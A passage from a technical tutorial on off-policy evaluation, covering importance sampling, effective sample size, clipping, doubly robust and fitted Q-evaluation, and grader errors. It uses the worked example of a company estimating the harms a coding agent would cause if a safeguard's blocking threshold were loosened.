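The standard error is about 67, up from 55 under the flat 5%, even though the company releases more than twice as many calls (2,380 instead of 1,000) and causes about 16 harms instead of 8. Two thirds of the squared error comes from the top group, where each harm adds 100 to the estimate.

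In about 74% of months, none of the 20 or so calls released from the top group does harm, and the estimate averages 130. In another 22%, exactly one does, and the estimate averages 230. The long-run average is correct at 160, but one call can determine whether the company stays under its limit in a given month.

The reported standard error is misleading too, because the company must calculate it from the harms it saw. In the months without a harm in the top group, the calculation gives about 39 instead of 67, so the estimate looks most precise when it is too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. In one of their examples, the data come from 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target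 is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even though the estimate was still wrong.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If five released calls have weights of 5, 5, 10, 25 and 100, the weights sum to 145 and their squares sum to 10,775. Then $n_{\text{eff}} = 21{,}025 / 10{,}775 \approx 1.95$, so the five calls provide about as much information as two equally weighted calls.

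Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives an example of how uneven the weights can become. He simulated a software project with ten tasks to estimate the very small chance that it would take more than 70 days. To see more delays, he made every task four times as long on average and then reweighted the results. The 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path worked much better, giving an effective sample size of about 7,470 from 200,000 simulations.

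The formula does not use the outcomes, which is a serious weakness when harms are rare. A month of releases has an effective sample size of 1,000 both at a flat 5% and with the sloping probabilities, but the standard error is about a fifth larger with the sloping probabilities. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the two distributions are identical. Every weight is 1, so the effective sample size equals the full sample, but the relative error still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

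They suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the formula. For harms scored 0 or 1, this means using only the records where harm occurred. The flat release has an effective sample size of 8, while the sloping release has about 5.5 despite causing twice as many harms. Dividing 1 by the square root of the effective sample size gives a rough relative error of 35% for the flat release and 43% for the sloping one.

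The company should also leave out the 980,000 calls that the change does not affect, since their weights of 1 would raise the effective sample size to about 725,000.

### How far apart the two policies can be

The weights vary more when the policies differ more. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that the accuracy of importance sampling depends on the chi-square divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals the variance of the weights. The effective sample size is roughly $n / (1 + \mathrm{Var}(w))$. In the band, a flat 5% release gives a variance of 19, so 20,000 proposed calls have an effective sample size of about 1,000.

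Chatterjee and Diaconis use another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight when the target policy chooses the actions:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right].$$

They show that importance sampling needs about $e^{D}$ records, provided that the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much. The estimate is likely to be close with far more records than this and wrong with far fewer. The requirement grows exponentially with $D$, so a moderate increase in $D$ can make a log too small to be useful. For one decision with a flat release probability, $e^{D}$ is 1 divided by that probability, which is 20 calls at 5% and 100 calls at 1%. In a session with many decisions, the weights multiply and the requirement grows much faster.

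For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target distribution with the same distribution restricted to cases where the event happens. With a harm rate of 0.8%, the company then needs about $20 / 0.008 = 2{,}500$ proposed calls in the band. Releasing 5% of them gives 125 releases, which matches the earlier rule of thumb of releasing enough calls to expect one harm. The company's 20,000 calls are only eight times the 2,500 needed. This result is a rough guide to scale and should not be used to choose an exact sample size. Owen calculates that using one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems to guarantee 95% success would take more than 6 trillion times $e^{D}$ records.

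*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge to the right answer as the event becomes rarer. In the band, this requires almost all the harms the target policy would cause to have weights that are small compared with the total number of harms. At a flat 5%, each harm has a weight of 20, which is 12.5% of the total of 160. With the sloping probabilities, almost a fifth of the harms have a weight of 100, or 62.5% of the total, so the company is far from meeting the condition for those harms.

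### Self-normalized weights

A 5% draw won't release exactly 1,000 calls. If 1,040 run by chance and 8 do harm, the plain estimate is still 160. Self-normalization corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The harm rate is then 8 out of 1,040, or about 154 harms a month. This method introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

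This correction reduces the variance very little when harms are rare. If every call has the same release probability, it multiplies the variance by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the harm rate. In Manapat's made-up fraud example, where 80% of the blocked payments were fraudulent, it would cut the variance by 80%. With a harm rate of 0.8%, it cuts the variance by only 0.8%, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many harms occurred rather than how many calls ran.

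A related method subtracts a constant from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterward. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, with the best constant, this method is at least as accurate as self-normalization in large samples. For the sloping releases, it would reduce the variance by about 1%.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that self-normalization biases the estimate when coverage fails, because it divides by a mean weight that is no longer 1. Suppose the company excludes 2,000 dangerous calls from the draw, releases 900 of the other 18,000 and sees 7 harms. The plain estimate for the whole band is 140, which assumes the excluded calls are harmless. The self-normalized estimate is about 156, which assumes they cause harm at the same rate as the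 rest. Both are probably too low, since the company excluded those calls for being more dangerous.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a maximum $M$ with $M$. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) recommends clipping because tiny propensities can otherwise make an estimate arbitrarily far from the true value.

With the sloping releases and a maximum weight of 25, a harm in the top group adds 25 to the estimate instead of 100. This lowers the standard error from 67 to 41, but it also lowers the average estimate from 160 to 137.5. The average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, still falls.

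Clipping is a poor choice for a company that wants to know whether the top group is dangerous. Suppose 6% of the calls in that group would do harm, instead of 1.5%. The band would then cause 250 harms a month, well over the limit, but the clipped estimate would average 160. The estimate is too low because clipping removes three quarters of the harm in the top group, which the company released least because it looked riskiest.

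Clipping lowers the estimate. This is more cautious when the outcome is a reward than when it is a harm, because a website that clips will tend to underrate a new policy, while an operator that clips will underrate the danger. The operator could correct for this by counting all the clipped weight as harmful, but here that would add 1,500 harms to the estimate and make it useless.

A better solution is to avoid large weights in the first place. Owen describes mixing some of the target distribution into the sampling distribution, which caps every weight. The company could do this by setting a minimum release probability. If it released 4% of the top group instead of 1%, no weight would exceed 25 and the standard error would fall to about 47 without any bias, but the company would expect to cause about one more harm a month.

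### Estimated propensities

When an operator has to estimate propensities, as with human approvals, *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) suggests machine-learning methods such as gradient boosting. Errors in the estimates cause errors in the forecast. If users approve 4% of some kind of command and the model estimates 5%, each harm counts as 20 instead of 25, and the forecast for those commands is a fifth too low. According to *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

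Estimated propensities can be useful even when the company knows the true ones. In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that estimating propensities from the same log often gives a smaller error than using the true values. The estimates do better because they correct for luck in which actions the log contains. If 1,040 of the 20,000 calls ran, the estimated propensity is 5.2% and the forecast is about 154, the same as with self-normalization.

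The company could also do this separately for each score group, using the share of calls that ran, but it should not make the groups too small. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that conditioning on more of the history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones. If none of the calls in a group ran, the group's estimated propensity is zero and the company has no estimate for that group.

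### Checks before trusting the number

The mean weight should be close to 1. Over the 20,000 calls in the band, it would usually fall between 0.94 and 1.06. If only 700 calls ran, the mean weight would be 0.70, and the company should look for wrong propensities or for staff who are holding calls back.

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) ran this check on over 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad showed between one and six products, which the target policy would have chosen at random. The logging policy gave every choice some probability, so the mean weight should have been 1. It was 0.98 for ads with one product but 0.37 for ads with five, because even this log was missing rare choices with very large weights. For the five-product ads, the plain estimate was 59 clicks per 10,000 ads and the self-normalized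 one was 157. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore also a sign that the log may be missing high-weight choices.

The estimate can be wrong even when the mean weight is near 1. If staff quietly stop 10 of the 1,000 released calls, the mean weight only falls to 0.99. But if those 10 include 5 of the 8 harms, the estimate falls from 160 to 60.

The company should also check the largest weight's share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a threshold such as 1%, using the average share over repeated samples. The share is 0.1% with the flat release and 0.5% with the sloping one, so both would pass. Among the harms alone, however, one call in the top group can account for 100 of the total weight of 230, or 43%. Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which the check fails, where half of the target's probability is on one case that the log is unlikely to contain. Until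 that case turns up, all the weights are equal and the check doesn't detect the problem. The mean weight would still reveal it, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows Owen in rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the number of records. Both release plans pass with 5%, so the company should also calculate the effective sample size for the harms alone. Propensities estimated from human approvals need another check because some may be tiny. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) uses a number called k-hat to describe how extreme the largest weights are, and treats the effective sample size as unreliable when k-hat is above 0.5.

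Finally, the company should break the results down by score, because totals can be misleading, as in the kidney stone example from Bottou and colleagues.

A typical month with the sloping probabilities might look like this:

| Risk score | Calls that ran | Harms | Weight | Estimated harms if all ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to below 55 | 1,600 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 55 to below 60 | 600 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
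| 60 to below 65 | 160 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 65 to below 70 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 2,380 | 16 | | 140 |

The total is 140, with a reported standard error of 42, but it could be too low because the zero in the last row comes from only 20 calls. If 10% of the calls in that group were harmful, the group would add 200 harms a month, and the company would still see no harm in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time. The company could release more calls from this group before deciding. Alternatively, it could raise the threshold only to 65, and the estimate of 140 would then no longer depend on those 20 calls.

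## Adding a model of harm: doubly robust estimators

Importance sampling gives a weight of zero to the 19,000 calls in the band that stayed blocked, although the log records which command the agent proposed in each one, which files it would have touched and what had happened earlier in the session. A fitted outcome model can use these details to produce a prediction, $\hat q$, of how likely a call is to do harm if it runs. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the released calls to correct them.

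### The direct method

The direct method uses only the outcome model. The company fits the model to calls with known outcomes, applies it to all 20,000 calls in the band and adds up the predicted probabilities. It uses no weights, so a single harm cannot move the forecast by 20 or 100.

The best training data would be released calls, but a month of releases contains only 8 harms, too few to learn much from. Calls that score below 50 caused about 5,000 harms a month, so the company might train on those instead. Suppose it does, and the model learns that certain deletions are dangerous. The model predicts a 15% risk for each of the 400 such deletions in the band and a risk of about 0.3% for each of the other 19,600 calls. That comes to about 60 harms from each group, for a total forecast of about 120.

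The true number is 160, because the band also contains 200 changes to access rights, 40 of which would do harm. These changes rarely score below 50, and the few that do are harmless, so the model rates them all as safe and misses the harmful ones. More data from below the threshold would not help, because it would contain the same kinds of calls. Testing the model on allowed calls held out from training would not reveal the problem either.

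Dudík and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the direct method, because analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy, and it may therefore be accurate mainly for cases irrelevant to that policy. In a simulation in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008), a wrong model explained 81% of the variation in the known outcomes, and the usual plots of its errors showed little sign of a problem.

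### Correcting the model with released calls

The released calls show how far off the model is. In the band, where the target policy runs every call, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\text{harms} = \sum_{\text{all calls}} \hat q_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{released calls}} \frac{1}{p_i}\,(Y_i - \hat q_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the release probability. The first sum is the direct method. The second takes the model's error on each released call and weights it in the same way that importance sampling weights a harm.

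Suppose the model predicts 7 harms among the 1,000 released calls and 8 occur. The estimate is

$$120 + 20 \times (8 - 7) = 140.$$

Importance sampling gave 160. The doubly robust estimate is lower because the draw happened to release 27 of the 400 dangerous deletions, when 20 would be typical. The model therefore predicted 7 harms among the released calls instead of the usual 6, which made the correction smaller. Over many months, the released calls would average 8 harms against a prediction of 6, and the correction would average 40, exactly the number of harms the model misses.

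For a general target policy, the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Survey statisticians developed estimators of this form in the 1970s, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied them to logged decisions such as which ad to show.

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. An example with one call in the band shows why. If the call ran, it would do harm with probability $q$. Its true release probability is $p$, but the company believes it is $\hat p$.

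1. The call always contributes the prediction $\hat q$.
2. With probability $p$ it also runs, and the company adds $(Y - \hat q)/\hat p$. If there is no unmeasured confounding, $Y$ averages $q$ among the calls that run, so this adds $\frac{p}{\hat p}(q - \hat q)$ on average.
3. Adding the two parts and subtracting the true value, $q$, gives the average error:

$$\hat q + \frac{p}{\hat p}(q - \hat q) - q = (\hat q - q)\left(1 - \frac{p}{\hat p}\right).$$

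The error is a product, so it is zero if either the model is right ($\hat q = q$) or the propensity is right ($\hat p = p$). With random release, the company knows the propensities because it set them, so even a very inaccurate model can't bias the estimate. A good model can make the estimate more precise.

### How much precision the model adds

With a 5% release, the squared standard error is on average

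$$19 \sum_i \Big[\, q_i(1-q_i) + (\hat q_i - q_i)^2 \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all 20,000 calls. The second term measures the model's errors, and a perfect model removes it. The first term is the chance involved in whether a call with a given risk does harm, and it remains however good the model is.

When harms are rare, nearly all the uncertainty is in the first term. If every call in the band has a true risk of 0.8%, a model that rates them all correctly cuts the variance by only 0.8%, no more than self-normalization did, and leaves the standard error at about 55. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, note that the variance can stay high even with a perfect model if outcomes are noisy and weights are large.

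The model helps only if it identifies the particular calls that would do harm. If it gives each of the 160 harmful calls a risk of 0.5 and all the others almost none, the standard error falls to about 28. But this assumes that no harmless call is also given a risk of 0.5. If the model is calibrated, half the calls it rates at 0.5 are harmless, and the standard error is about 39.

For a calibrated model, the share of the variance that it removes equals the average risk it gives to the calls that turn out harmful:

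| Average predicted risk of harmful calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.8% (every call rated alike) | 55 |
| 10% | 52 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 90% | 17 |

The model in the example rates most of the harmful calls at 0.3% and lowers the standard error only to about 53. The estimates of 140 and 160 differ by much less than that, so the company shouldn't treat 140 as a much safer result.

A company that wants a more precise estimate would probably gain more from recording better information than from using a more elaborate model. For example, a deletion is much less likely to do harm if the files have a backup. If the log recorded whether a backup existed, the model could assign a high risk to some deletions and almost none to the rest.

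### Keeping the model's training data separate

The proof above assumes that the model's predictions are fixed before the outcomes are observed. If the company trains the model on the same released calls that it uses for the correction, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a model that memorized the 8 harmful calls would give each of them a risk of 1 and every other call a risk of 0. It would make no errors on the released calls, so the correction and the estimated standard error would both be zero, and the forecast would be 8 harms a month instead of 160.

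A model trained only on calls below 50 avoids this problem, but it can't learn about changes to access rights. Cross-fitting lets the company train on the released calls too:

1. Split the calls in the band into two halves at random, keeping each session together.
2. Train a model on the first half, along with any calls from outside the band.
3. Use this model to make a doubly robust estimate of the harms in the second half.
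4. Swap the halves, repeat, and add the two estimates.

Every released call then contributes to the correction, but only for a model that was not trained on its outcome. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) proposes this with any number of parts. Each model learns from about 4 harms in the band with two parts and about 7 with ten. The company can also train on releases from earlier months. Either way, it should choose the model before seeing the final estimate, or it may end up trying models until one gives a number below 200.

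### When the model and the propensities are both wrong

Operators that estimate propensities from human approvals can get both the propensities and the outcome model wrong. If both errors are modest, the doubly robust estimate is still close to the true value. In the earlier case, users approve 4% of a kind of command and the operator estimates 5%, which makes importance sampling a fifth too low. If the commands would cause 100 harms and the outcome model predicts 70, the doubly robust estimate averages $70 + 0.8 \times 30 = 94$.

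The doubly robust estimate can also be worse than the model's forecast alone. If users approve 20% and the operator estimates 2%, each approved command gets ten times the weight it should. The estimate is then $70 + 10 \times 30 = 370$, much further from 100 than the model's forecast of 70. The estimate is worse whenever the estimated propensity is less than half the true one, because the correction then overshoots by more than the model's original error.

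Kang and Schafer's simulation shows how severe the problem can be. They estimated a population average of 210 when about half the outcomes were missing, using a slightly wrong outcome model and a slightly wrong propensity model. Both produced values that had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct ones. Kang and Schafer measured the typical error (the root mean squared error) over 1,000 simulated samples:

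| Method | Samples of 200 | Samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting alone | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 157.2 |

The doubly robust estimate was the worst of the three, and it got worse with more data. A few cases had tiny estimated propensities and therefore enormous weights, and larger samples contained more extreme weights. An operator that works with approvals should compare the three estimates and inspect the largest weights. If the doubly robust estimate is far from the other two, it may well be the wrong one.

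Double robustness doesn't remove confounding either, because the outcome model and the propensities use the same recorded information. In the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, reweighting the approved ones gave an estimate of 10 harms when the true number was 50. A model fitted to the approved deletions also predicts 10. It predicts the correct number of harms among the approved deletions, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is also 10.

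The doubly robust method also can't repair missing coverage. If a call has no chance of running, it contributes only the model's prediction, which no outcome can correct. Suppose the model predicts 12 harms among the 2,000 dangerous calls that the company left out of the random release. The doubly robust estimate for the whole band includes those 12 without any check, and its standard error doesn't reflect the uncertainty about them. If the company released no calls, the doubly robust estimate would equal the direct method's estimate. The company should report the prediction for calls without coverage separately, along with the possible range of 0 to 2,000 harms.

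### Sessions with several decisions

In a session with several decisions, running one call can change what the agent does next. Jiang and Li extend the estimator to this case by working backward from the last step. The prediction $\hat q(x_t,a_t)$ now covers all the harm from step $t$ to the end of the session, and $\hat v(x_t)$ is its average over the actions that the target policy might take. The estimate from step $t$ onward is

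$$D_t = \hat v(x_t) + w_t\big(Y_t + D_{t+1} - \hat q(x_t,a_t)\big),$$

with $D = 0$ after the last step. Each step is an ordinary doubly robust estimate in which the "outcome" is any harm at that step plus the estimate for the rest of the session.

Suppose a session contains two calls in the band, the company releases both through separate 5% draws, and the second does harm. The model predicted a risk of 1% for the second call and 2% for the session as a whole. Then $D_2 = 0.01 + 20 \times 0.99 = 19.81$ and $D_1 = 0.02 + 20 \times (19.81 - 0.02) \approx 396$. Plain importance sampling would count this session as $20 \times 20 = 400$ harms, so the model barely lowers the count. If it had predicted 50% at both steps, the session would count as about 200. Because the weights still multiply, doubly robust estimates can also fail in long agent sessions.

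A better formula cannot avoid this without further assumptions. Jiang and Li prove that if every history of a task leads to a separate future, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than theirs with a perfect model.

They also tested whether the method helps in deciding whether to replace a current policy with a new one, a decision much like the company's. They used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to get up a steep hill, and recorded data from a policy that acted at random. They used part of the data to produce candidate policies and the rest to give each candidate a cautious score, its estimated value minus a multiple of the standard error. They adopted the candidate with the best score, or kept the random policy if no candidate scored higher than it.

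This procedure found much better policies with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling, whose estimates didn't support moving far from the random policy. To check whether the improvement came with less safety, Jiang and Li repeated the experiment with candidate policies trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 recorded runs and the same safety margin, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling. Both became less safe as the margin shrank. Mountain Car is a favorable case, though, because its physics are deterministic, so a model can predict what will happen much more easily than it could predict rare harms from a coding agent.

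### Variants that aim for lower variance

*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) fits the model to minimize the variance of the final estimate instead of the model's ordinary prediction error. When the target policy always runs the call, each released call gets a weight of $(1-p)/p^2$ in training. With the sloping release probabilities, a call from the top group (released at 1%) counts 495 times as much as one from the bottom group (released at 20%), so the fit prioritizes the calls whose prediction errors add most to the variance. This adds no bias when the propensities are known. At a flat 5%, all the weights are equal and the method is the same as ordinary fitting.

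Other variants allow some bias. SWITCH, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses importance sampling or the doubly robust estimate where weights are small, and the outcome model alone where weights exceed a threshold. With the sloping releases and a threshold of 25, it would use the model's predictions for the 2,000 calls in the top group instead of their outcomes.

Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the estimated variance and the largest squared bias that the model could cause. Under this rule, the company would rightly not switch to the model for the top group. Dropping that group's outcomes removes a variance of about 2,970, but the model could be wrong by up to 2,000 harms, a squared bias of 4 million. Switching would make sense only if the company could be sure that the model was wrong by less than about 54 harms.

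*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) proposes a doubly robust estimator with self-normalized weights. In small samples it is biased toward the logging policy's results, so if the safeguard works, the looser version looks safer than it is. The paper's second method, MAGIC, blends this estimator with a purely model-based one to minimize the estimated squared error. When Wang and colleagues tested MAGIC's way of choosing the blend on single decisions, it tended to use the model alone because it underestimated the model's bias.

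All these methods penalize an estimate equally whether it is 50 harms too low or 50 too high. A company deciding whether to loosen a safeguard should care more about underestimating harm, so it should usually prefer the unbiased version.

### When an AI grader supplies the labels

So far, $Y$ has been the true outcome. In practice, someone has to judge whether each session was harmful, and a company may use a language model as the grader. The grader's mistakes enter the estimate as if they were real outcomes. The doubly robust correction doesn't remove them, because it compares the outcome model's predictions with the grader's labels.

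False alarms matter most when harms are rare. Suppose the grader catches 6 of the 8 harms among the released calls but also flags 1% of the harmless calls, or about 10. It then counts 16 harms instead of 8, so importance sampling forecasts 320 harms instead of 160.

The same false-alarm rate among blocked calls has the opposite effect. The grader would wrongly report 190 harms in the 19,000 sessions where the filter blocked the call. The company subtracts harms that follow blocks, so these errors would make the change look 200 harms a month safer. The false alarms in the two groups would cancel if the grader made them at the same rate in both, but this is unlikely, because sessions where the call ran contain different things for the grader to misread.

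A sample of calls labeled by hand can correct for the grader's errors. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction-powered inference, which averages a model's labels over a large set of cases and then adds the average difference between the true and predicted labels in a small checked set. This is the doubly robust idea, with the grader as the model and human review in place of random release.

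A simple random sample works poorly here. If people check 200 of the 1,000 released calls, each grader error that they find counts five times, and the release weight multiplies this by another 20. The resulting standard error from labeling alone is about 139 harms. It is much better to check all 16 flagged calls and a random half of the 984 unflagged ones. Suppose the reviewers reject 10 of the flags and find 1 harm that the grader missed. The corrected count is

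$$16 - 10 + \frac{1}{0.5} = 8,$$

which gives the right forecast of 160. Labeling then adds a standard error of about 28, and the total rises only from 55 to about 62.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the checked cases come from the same population as the rest. So the company can't measure the grader's errors on ordinary traffic and apply them to the band, and it needs separate samples for released and blocked calls. It may be simplest to have people label all 1,000 released calls. The grader saves more work on the 19,000 blocked calls, where a missed harm has a weight of only about 1.05 before any sampling weight.

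## Why long agent sessions make the estimates unstable

Each decision in an agent's session affects what the agent sees next. To forecast how a new policy would perform over whole sessions, an analyst has to weight each logged session by how much more or less likely it is under that policy. The weight is the product of one factor per step, so it can become extremely large or small in a long session. This problem is severe when the agent itself changes. It is much milder when the operator only loosens a safeguard, but it can return if the looser safeguard releases several calls in one session.

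### The weight of a session

To get the probability of a session, we start with the probability of its first context. For each step, we then multiply by the probability that the policy takes the recorded action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. The first context and the environment's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when we divide. For a session of $T$ steps this leaves

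$$w_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}.$$

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its agent. At each step, the old model searched the code half the time and opened a file the other half. The new model searches 72.4% of the time. A search then has a weight of 1.45 and opening a file has a weight of 0.55, so the squared weight averages 1.2 per step. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a session with $T$ steps is the one-step average raised to the power $T$. For 50 steps, this is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. The effective sample size is roughly the number of sessions divided by this figure, so 100,000 logged sessions provide about as much information as 11.

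The weights are so uneven because the old agent rarely did what the new agent would usually do. More than half of the new agent's sessions would contain at least 36 searches, but only about 130 of the 100,000 logged sessions do. A session with 25 searches, the most common number in the log, has a weight of 0.004.

An effective sample size calculated from the logged weights would come out higher than 11, because the figure of 9,100 comes mostly from sessions with around 44 searches, and the log almost certainly contains none of these. Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion is less pessimistic. It requires about 180 sessions, plus a margin, if the outcome is common, but about 180,000 if one session in 1,000 ends in harm.

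Real model changes tend to be larger than this. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied a coding agent's sessions partway through and let a different model continue. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the original model's in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. Agents also write free text, and the old model assigns almost no probability to most of what a new one would write. If it assigns zero probability to even one step, coverage fails for the whole session.

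### Counting only the decisions before a harm

A decision at step 40 cannot cause harm at step 10. Per-decision weighting, which Precup, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2000, therefore weights each harm only by the decisions up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^{(i)}_{1:t}\, Y^{(i)}_t .$$

In the search example, the average squared weight is about 6 for a harm at step 10 and 38 for one at step 20, but still 9,100 at step 50. The method also requires knowing when each harm occurred. If reviewers can say only that a session ended badly, the analyst has to use the full product.

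Dropping the later factors does not always reduce the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step task in which the variance is 0.12 with whole-session weighting and 0.24 with per-decision weighting. Errors at different steps can partly cancel when they share a weight, and separate weights can prevent this. An operator who counts at most one harm per session avoids the problem because there is only one term to weight.

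Using only the weight of the step where the harm happened corrects the choice of action at that step, but not the history leading up to it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, explains that these histories still come from the old policy.

### Weighting by how often situations occur

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, or state. If $d_\pi(x)$ and $d_\mu(x)$ are the shares of time that the policies spend in state $x$, the weight of a step is

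$$\frac{d_\pi(x)}{d_\mu(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

Their example is an agent that moves around a circle of states. If the old policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the new one moves counterclockwise 80% of the time, the average squared weight of a 50-step session is about $4 \times 10^{25}$. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so the first ratio is always 1 and the average squared weight of a step is 3.25, however long the agent runs.

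Using visit ratios only works if the state contains everything that affects what happens next (the Markov assumption). The log must also include every state the new policy would visit, and the analyst has to estimate the ratios because nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves. For a coding agent, the full state would include the transcript and the contents of every file. Two sessions would almost never share a state, and the visit ratio would again be the product of weights. A summary such as "tests failing, three files changed" recurs across sessions, but it may leave out the detail that makes the next call dangerous.

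A longer log from the same policy doesn't add states that the policy never reaches. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) therefore combines a log with a limited number of trial sessions, directed at states that the target policy visits often but the log covers poorly. This combination improved the estimates in a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a study based on Waymo driving data, all of which have far simpler states than a software project.

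### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation, introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), replaces the weights with a series of regressions. For a session of fixed length, it works backward:

1. Fit a model that predicts harm at the last step from the context and the action.
2. For the step before, add any harm recorded there to the model's prediction for the next context, averaged over what the target policy would do in that context. Fit a new model to these sums.
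3. Repeat back to the first step, then average the predictions over the starting contexts.

The result is an outcome model for the rest of the session, which the analyst can use alone or in a doubly robust estimator.

The standard theory assumes that the chosen type of model can represent the result of every backward step. When its assumptions hold, the main error term in *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (2024) is proportional to $T^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 50 to 100 steps takes 8 times as many sessions for the same accuracy. With multiplied weights, the search example would need about 9,100 times as many sessions for the same increase in length.

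When the assumptions fail, each regression can magnify the errors of the one before. If the errors grow by 10% a step, they are 117 times as large after 50 steps. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that for some problems such growth is unavoidable, even if the model can represent the true values exactly. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) removes the requirement about backward steps by weighting the regressions by how often each state occurs, but this brings back the problem of estimating those frequencies.

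### A test on language-model agents

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* compared these approaches in June 2026 on four benchmarks: HotpotQA (answering questions by looking things up), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The logs held 256 to 744 sessions, which averaged 6 to 30 steps depending on the benchmark.

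The study had six configurations, each with a log from one set of agents and a different agent to evaluate. Each evaluated agent had five versions, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, and every version was run to find its true score. The sixth configuration combined two agents, so it had ten versions. With half the actions random, the weights of sessions in the same log spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

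The table shows how well each method ranked the versions. A rank correlation of +1 means the right order and −1 means the exact reverse.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
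| Learned world model | +0.82 | +0.67 |

Some doubly robust estimates reached $6 \times 10^{20}$, even though the scores lie between 0 and 1. The +0.48 for self-normalized weights is misleading because a single session often had nearly all the weight, and some of the apparent successes came from numbers too small for the computer to store.

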